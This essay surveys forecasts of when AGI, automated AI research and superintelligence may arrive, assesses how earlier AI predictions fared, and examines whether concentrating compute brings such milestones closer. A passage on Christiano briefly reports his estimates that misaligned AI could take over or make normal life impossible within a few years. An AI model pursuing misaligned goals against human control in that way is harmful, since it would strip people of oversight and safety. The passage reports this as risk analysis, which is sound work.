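- They extended the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, in a straight line. This gave July or September 2027 for SAR.
- They extended the growth in how much more work researchers say AI lets them do. This gave mid-2028, although such reports may be too generous.
- They extended Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated, which gave late 2027.
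- They measured how much extra research speed each gain on an index of AI capabilities now brings. Depending on how much automation had happened a year earlier, this gave July or December 2027.
- They ran their own simulation of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027.

The results span about a year and a half, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Several of them rely on METR's estimate or on reports by people who use the systems. If Anthropic's progress turned out to be less unusual than METR thought, several of the dates would move later together.

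The simulation is the least reliable of these methods. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters accept that their model was wrong in some way but have not worked out how. The February date therefore comes from a small, unusual set of runs of that flawed model. Among those runs, the ones that also matched a slower pace in May gave later dates. The straight-line estimates are cruder, but they do not depend on the model correctly explaining what happened.

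Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, welcomed the update but disagreed with it. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slowed development down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also complained that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a research paper from September, finds that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it, but leaves open whether an explosion would follow.

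### What company leaders have said

Hassabis has brought his date for AGI forward twice in less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, possibly sooner, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

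He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public pay attention. That is a reason to treat his tone with caution, though it doesn't show that he privately expects a later date. He still thinks several abilities are missing, including the ability to keep learning after training.

Amodei's most concrete prediction in 2026 was about something narrower than AGI. At Davos in January, according to Observer, he said the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, which means by January 2027 at the latest. That would be a large change, but writing software is only part of AI research, and AI research is only part of what AGI would have to do. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had already predicted AGI within five years, as had the heads of OpenAI and Google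 DeepMind.

Altman's best-known date is a target. In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI's internal goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might totally fail to meet it. A company can sensibly set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting, so March 2028 is not his median forecast.

Clark made the boldest claim when he told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In the lecture, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defined the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI contributions to longstanding mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate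 remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

These are signs that AI is contributing to research, but Clark's own definition requires more than that. Ten times as much code need not mean ten times as much progress, and he described the scientific examples as "first signs" that AI may be able to work at the frontier. He expects the general speed-up of science in "the coming years". He also quoted Vinge, whose singularity required intelligence greater than any human's. Clark is best understood as claiming that a process has started, so someone could agree with him and still expect AGI in 2040.

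Wang gave no year. In a November social media post reported by Common Dreams, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year would greatly affect the future. He said forthcoming models could automate AI research, and that this might produce a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of the warning but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's work.

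### Christiano and Hinton

Christiano helped develop the training method behind today's chatbots and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month, he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he gave numerical estimates for several related events that are easy to confuse.

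He gave his clearest date for superintelligence in an interview published on 16 November. According to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, a repost of a Japanese report, he saw about a one-third chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if development continued at its current pace. The report describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. He pointed to METR's estimate and hundreds of mathematical results that the latest models had produced in about a month.

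A week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had talked mainly about danger. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report on the same lectures, adds that he saw perhaps a 20% chance of AI's misaligned goals making normal life impossible within a year. He also put the chance of an eventual takeover at roughly 50% if companies develop AI in the fastest and easiest way.

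None of the lecture figures is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because a takeover requires both powerful AI and a failure to control it. We also can't divide the 20% by the one-third to find how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be, because he included collateral damage in the 20%, and weaker systems might cause some of that damage.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has been telling audiences AI might become smarter than people within ten years. He said in November that Christiano's talk of eighteen months terrified even him, and that he planned to pass it on to the leaders of the European Union. Hinton got the shorter date from Christiano, so his warning isn't independent evidence for it.

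Christiano has a connection to OpenAI, but he wants the company and its rivals to pause some of their research on more capable systems until they can make those systems safe. Such a pause would not clearly serve OpenAI's commercial interest.

### The later dates

The strongest numerical case for a later date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because its members had to give probabilities. The upper quartile of the experts' median forecast is 2065, which means a 25% chance that AGI comes after that year, assuming it comes this century. It does not mean that one expert in four expects AGI after 2065. The forecast also includes a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

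The institute also asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans, which would include a singularity in Vinge's sense. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 was the most likely outcome.

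These forecasters had taken recent progress into account. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups came to expect a larger impact, but their views changed much less than those of the people who follow AI laboratories most closely.

Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert whom Antena 3 quoted in January, said many people had lengthened their timelines because AI performs so unevenly. He argued that AI would need far more practical skill in messy situations for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, and that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete transformation of society. Observer similarly argues that even if AI stopped improving today, institutions and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb what developers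 have already released.

Murray's argument about inertia is persuasive about when AI will transform the economy. It is less relevant to SAR, which a company could reach on its own computers while hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. His point about uneven performance matters more for SAR, because a research system that does nine steps well but fails at the tenth still needs a person.

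Other sceptics reject the near dates without giving later ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he thinks AI may worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario that leads to human extinction in the near term. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams' article on Wang, said, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thinks the danger lies in the people who control the software.

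A collection of published dates will lean early, because people who expect a milestone soon are more likely to publish a date for it than people who find the whole idea confused. A critic can reasonably say "I see no good reason to expect this soon" without naming a year, but that answer can't be averaged with the dates.

### Why the dates differ

Some of the largest gaps between dates come from differing definitions. "Superintelligence" can mean Christiano's AI strong enough to overthrow a government or Wang's thousandfold superiority in every field. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition that defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another that also requires a robot able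 to assemble a model car. Its users have consistently expected the second several years later. Wording can also move a date when the meaning barely changes, as the 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey shows.

Forecasts by people who follow AI closely depend most on when they were made. Lifland moved his median for SAR by about three years between August and November 2026, without changing the milestone. The average researcher's forecast changes more slowly, but the AI Impacts date for every task still moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 waves. Optimism in Silicon Valley therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between that December 2024 answer and a company leader's statement from November 2026.

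Conditions have a smaller effect where it can be calculated, changing the Forecasting Research Institute's median by about seven years. The effect may be much larger for the AI Futures Project, whose members forecast SAR in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the same post, they called for a pause, and their forecast would no longer apply if governments or companies followed that advice.

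The forecasters still disagree after these adjustments. TED-AI must beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it has to be at least as capable as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks TED-AI may arrive before 2028, while the institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050. The institute's limits on cost and its requirement that the panel agree could explain a few years of that gap. METR's report, which came out after the panel had answered, explains a few more. But in January 2026, well before that report, the AI Futures Project was already forecasting superintelligence for 2034, sixteen years before the panel's date for AGI, which is easier to achieve.

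Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured disagreement among people who had answered identical questions at the same time. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even a perfectly worded question would leave a wide spread, and getting the experts to agree would remove only about half of it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

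## How well have such predictions held up?

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without it. These misses count against the forecasters less than they seem to, because until human-level AI exists, every date that passes is wrong, even one that turns out to be only slightly early. It is more useful to ask whether the forecasters knew anything that others didn't, and whether they tend to err in one direction.

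### The 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median response. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date uncorrected, since the database had about equal numbers of each. He and Sotala also separated experts, who worked in a relevant field such as AI research or software, from journalists, writers and amateurs.

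The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no detectable improvement. They had expected this because experts judge best when they do a task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, whereas someone forecasting the first human-level AI may never find out.

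That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With groups of only 62 and 33, the true shares could differ by 15 or 20 percentage points without the comparison revealing it. Since none of the predictions had come true, Armstrong and Sotala could compare only how far ahead the predicted dates were, not how accurate they were.

"Expert" is also a broad label. AI Impacts (2015) divided a corrected version of the database into narrower groups and did find differences. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Many AGI researchers presumably already thought AGI was near when they entered the field, so this gap doesn't show which group knew more.

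The 95 predictions are also not a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, traced published AI forecasts to their sources. He found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates, and the difference was on the order of a decade.

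Repeatedly predicting that AI is 20 years away could be rational, even though the predicted date keeps moving back. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year and learns nothing that changes her mind. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then 50%, so she will say "20 years" whenever anyone asks. But the pattern does show that forecasters, as a group, had not learned much about when AI would come.

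### Do people pick dates within their own lifetimes?

A less charitable explanation is that people predict a marvellous technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed in the 1990s that colleagues who predicted that human minds would be copied into computers tended to expect it at about the time they would turn seventy.

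Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, about the share expected if the dates were spread evenly over 50 years. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If forecasters tended to choose dates near the end of their own lives, older ones should predict much shorter waits.

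These results count against the claim that people predict dates near the end of their own lives. They don't rule out the looser claim that most people choose a date they might live to see. But anyone of working age who says "20 years" fits that claim, whether or not fear of death influenced the prediction.

### The dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Simon's view of the job market was therefore more moderate than the famous sentence suggests, but his technical prediction still failed.

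I. J. Good made several predictions, including one in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted that the resulting intelligence explosion would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. These three central guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, all within Armstrong and Sotala's popular range. All of the predicted dates have passed, including the ends of their ranges.

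Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". On any ordinary meaning of "generation", that was wrong by the late 1990s. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed to him the more extreme prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists this among his failed predictions. It shouldn't be counted, because Minsky denied saying it and the article is unreliable. The article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as roaming freely when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

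Hans Moravec's predictions are harder to score. His ten-year estimate of 1974 assumed an Apollo-scale effort, which nobody made. The Archive lists a 1988 prediction of computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, but Moravec's later account of his 1988 book gives 2020 or 2030. The earlier date may be for an expensive machine and the later one for a cheap machine. If the 2010 date is his, that prediction failed, but the date for a cheap machine is still a few years away.

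The famous quotations also make the field look more confident than it was. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years and were wrong, but the largest group, 42%, said more than 50 years, or after 2022. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers then learned from the disappointment. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

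### Vinge and Kurzweil

In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The Archive marks him wrong because 2023 passed without it, but he also gave a window of 2005 to 2030, which is still open.

Ray Kurzweil's predictions for his two main dates, 2029 and 2045, can't be judged yet either. He has also made many shorter-range predictions that other people can check, though the results depend heavily on who checks them.

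| Who scored | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, one count | 108 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, another count | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A separate volunteer group | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The nine volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil*, organised by Armstrong, judged predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book. The figures for 2019, which appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, cover predictions from the same book. In each outside count, the judges could not decide whether the remaining predictions were right.

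Kurzweil's leniency about timing explains only a little of the gap. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes a breakdown of the 86% in which 12 of the 147 predictions were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, his score is still 78%. Vague wording probably matters more. If Kurzweil predicted that a gadget would be in common use, he may give himself credit once shops sell it, while a stricter judge would want evidence that people use it.

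The outside scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a sensible person would have scored by guessing. Some predictions were easy, such as that local roads would still be mostly conventional, while others were specific and bold. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed past futurists' record for his blog Cold Takes, was about as lenient.

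Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009, which is a reason to doubt his 2045 date for the singularity, since it was forty years away when he wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. Many of his misses were about hardware, such as virtual reality and chips made of carbon nanotubes. Several software predictions, including speech recognition and live translation, came true late. If he is right about what will happen but everything takes twice as long as he expects, the singularity will come in 2085.

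### Forecasts that were too cautious

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years surveyed experts gave for particular milestones with the years AI reached them. The experts expected AI to write simple Python programs and give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2026, but it did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. They also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which was too optimistic. Because they underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics, an average over all the milestones would hide both errors.

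Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a cleaner test. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
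| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on the whole, but they were too low on cybersecurity, computer use and, above all, revenue. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a sceptical group. The broader panels of experts and superforecasters that Todd examined also underestimated progress.

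Such a test doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust, because people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how soon, given those scores, AI will do every job.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario offers more to check than most forecasts because it is full of dated details. The group that wrote it knew that each detail made the whole story less likely to come true exactly. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

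Early checks found events running behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, put the delay at about a month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events would have fallen about three months behind in the roughly nine months since the scenario's publication.

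The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, an important measure, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation was behind. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research scored very badly. One author explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value, not because it had grown slowly.

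If progress had continued at 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Then they began moving their forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as in the original scenario.

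Nobody could have predicted this from the first year's grade, because the scenario's predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends. Its bold claim was that AI would then accelerate its own development. The same problem affects *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as still undecided.

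### Who gains from a short date?

Company leaders have a reason to say that AGI is near, because investors who believe them will pay more and researchers will want to join before it happens. Sincere leaders can be biased too, since people who doubt AGI are less likely to found a company to build it.

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6%, though it also gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Readers will be able to check the prediction within months.

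But people with much less to gain have also moved their predicted dates earlier. They include Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and whose group now wants development to pause, and the ordinary researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Commercial motives also explain a leader's optimism better than they explain a change in it. Demis Hassabis presumably always wanted Google DeepMind to look successful, yet he has moved his date for AGI earlier.

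Still, the outsiders are not fully independent of the companies, since the AI Futures Project's November revision relied partly on Anthropic's own figures.

Guessing at motives can also mislead. Some people who underestimated the Cybench scores had reasoned that companies would avoid reporting strong hacking abilities, but the companies reported them. A leader's stake in an early date is a good reason to discount a year he gives without evidence, but not to ignore a measurement that others can repeat.

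### How much weight a date deserves

A forecast of a single year several decades away deserves very little weight. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that forecasters often state such predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge, which makes them hard to learn from even in hindsight. Armstrong applied his findings to his own forecast. In 2012, according to John's *The Singularity* (2016), he gave an 80% range for AGI of something like five to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112.

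A range that wide does not justify assuming that AGI is far off. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews writes that he knew several people who staked their careers on AI in the 2010s, and that he thought it was a bad bet. He describes that as a mistake he needs to learn from. The people he writes about turned out to be right, while others bet on ideas that went nowhere. Even so, his dismissal was no better founded than an overconfident prediction of AGI's arrival date would have been.

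Forecasts deserve more weight when they cover only the next year or two, define the milestone exactly and give probabilities, especially if the forecaster has let others score earlier forecasts. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's dates deserve more weight than Kurzweil's 2045 or a chief executive's remark to a magazine. They are good evidence that automated AI research could arrive within a few years, but Lifland's large revision in November 2026 showed that they are too imprecise for planning around a particular year.

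## Why would concentrated resources bring the date closer?

People who expect the singularity soon often point to the money, compute and talent that a few companies have gathered. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI progress depends on compute and researchers.
2. Large firms can increase both faster than universities and small firms can.
3. Compute and researchers achieve more in one organisation than they would if many organisations shared them.
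4. Nothing else, such as a missing idea, holds AI back before it reaches the milestone.
5. The milestone therefore comes sooner than it would if more organisations shared the resources.

The milestone is usually AGI or the automation of AI research. Premise 1 is about the size of the resources and their growth, premise 2 is about growth, and premise 4 is about everything else. Only premise 3 is about concentration itself. Someone who rejects premise 3 can still argue that large and growing budgets bring the date closer, as Ben Goertzel does when he says enough effort could produce a singularity in ten years.

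Premise 2 leaves a gap, because a firm can increase its own compute by taking over someone else's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit for AI compute. The deal moved compute from xAI to Anthropic without adding to the world total. The argument works only if the firms' money leads manufacturers to make chips they would not otherwise have made, or brings people into AI research who would otherwise have done something else.

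### Aschenbrenner's case for scale

The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In the abstract for his talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Together, the two trends are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He adds gains from "unhobbling", his word for turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work by itself.

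Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expected the trends to continue, so he predicted another jump of the same size by 2027, which he said made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". His count of orders of magnitude is solid, but the comparison with children is much looser, because the count doesn't show which abilities the next 10,000-fold increase will bring.

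The second stage is an intelligence explosion. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a few more years of growth in compute could let companies run as many as 100 million automated researchers, each equivalent to a human one and possibly faster. Aschenbrenner thinks they could make a decade's algorithmic progress in a single year. At half an order of magnitude a year, that matches his figure of at least five orders of magnitude. But the extra researchers would have to speed up progress tenfold while sharing a limited supply of compute for their experiments, and whether they could depends on the returns to research.

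Aschenbrenner also predicted that big technology companies would each be willing to invest "many hundreds of billions (at least)" in expanding AI, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he had a stake in the prediction, but it has held up well. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year.

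Almost all of this is about size and growth. Aschenbrenner discusses concentration later, when he predicts that superintelligence will become the United States' most important national defence project.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed such a project in November 2024. The top recommendation in its annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems that would be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission gave no specific plan for the investment.

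The commission's main concern was who would achieve AGI first. After interviewing two of the commissioners, Axios (2025) reported that the commission wanted it to be the United States, and that outcompeting China had broad support in both parties. But a national project could put one country ahead without making AGI come much earlier, for example by keeping chips away from its rival.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how such a project could affect training compute. They imagined that the American government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI resources, and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They were not predicting or recommending this.

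Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of that for costs other than hardware and assumed that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. After three years, the project would have enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Their second estimate, which extended the growth of Nvidia's sales to American customers, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

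The two estimates are close because American companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-sized programme would, so the government's money adds little to the total. Nearly all of the speed-up in this calculation comes from concentration, so the calculation is the clearest available test of how much difference premise 3 could make.

Berg and Ho estimate a speed-up of about two years. At the usual growth rate of fourfold a year, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so companies acting separately would not have reached a run of this size until around the end of 2029. Pooling the companies' compute would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have, equal to about one year of normal growth. Most of the other year must come from putting an unusually large share of the pooled compute into one training run.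 The drawback is that during those 100 days, researchers could not use the same chips to test new methods, and companies could not use them to serve customers.

The newer figures give a similar result. By Epoch AI's rough estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone. A merger of all five would therefore give OpenAI the compute it would otherwise reach in a little under a year, at fourfold annual growth.

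Berg and Ho also checked whether there would be enough electricity. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City uses on average but less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that American companies planned to install in 2027. They admit that their calculation leaves out other difficulties. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, and such a large purchase might raise their price. Developers also run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time no matter how many chips are available.

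Even if everything went to plan, two years of extra growth in training compute would bring AGI two years closer only if training compute were the limiting factor, as premises 1 and 4 imply. If AGI also needed four more years of progress in algorithms, researchers would still have to wait for that progress after the giant training run finished.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, both China and the United States pool compute. The Chinese government devotes about half of the country's AI compute to a single national effort. In one of the two endings, the American president makes the trailing companies sell most of their compute to the leading one, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. That 2.5-fold increase equals about eight months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. But in this ending the leading company slows down to make its systems safe, and the added compute is meant to protect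 its lead while it does so. Concentration could therefore allow a later date as well as an earlier one.

### Who owns the compute, and who uses it?

The word "concentrated" suggests that a few companies have most of the compute. That is true of ownership, but much less true of use.

| Who | Share of AI compute | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| All private companies | About 80% in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019 | Ownership of known AI supercomputers |
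| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 | Ownership of AI chips worldwide |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta | Probably less than half at the end of 2025 | Use of working AI chips, whoever owns them |
| OpenAI alone | 10–15% at the end of 2025 | Use of working AI chips, whoever owns them |

The figures for private companies come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also found that the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true change may be larger, because companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their machines. But universities can rent compute from companies, and a falling share doesn't have to mean less compute. If the world total triples while the public share halves, public bodies have 50% more compute than before.

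Epoch AI calculated the 71% for the five largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, which rent much of this compute to others. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. The hyperscalers' share of ownership matters for prices and bargaining power, but premise 3 is about what one organisation can do with the chips it uses.

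By that measure, AI compute was not very concentrated at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and they were competing with one another. Epoch AI calls its estimates of these shares tentative, and Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI. But no developer was near the 50% share that the leading company in *AI 2027* reaches.

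However, the leaders' share is rising. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more with the same electricity, its compute grew faster than its power supply, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, or about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that stock and keep growing fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, their share will rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry as a whole.

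Some of this growth takes compute from other buyers. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. This suggests that the two companies were bidding against other customers for chips that manufacturers could not supply quickly enough. But the world's stock of compute could not have tripled if the leaders had only taken it from others. Their rising revenue and the expectations they created helped to fund new chips, so premise 2 is at least partly true of total compute as well as of individual firms.

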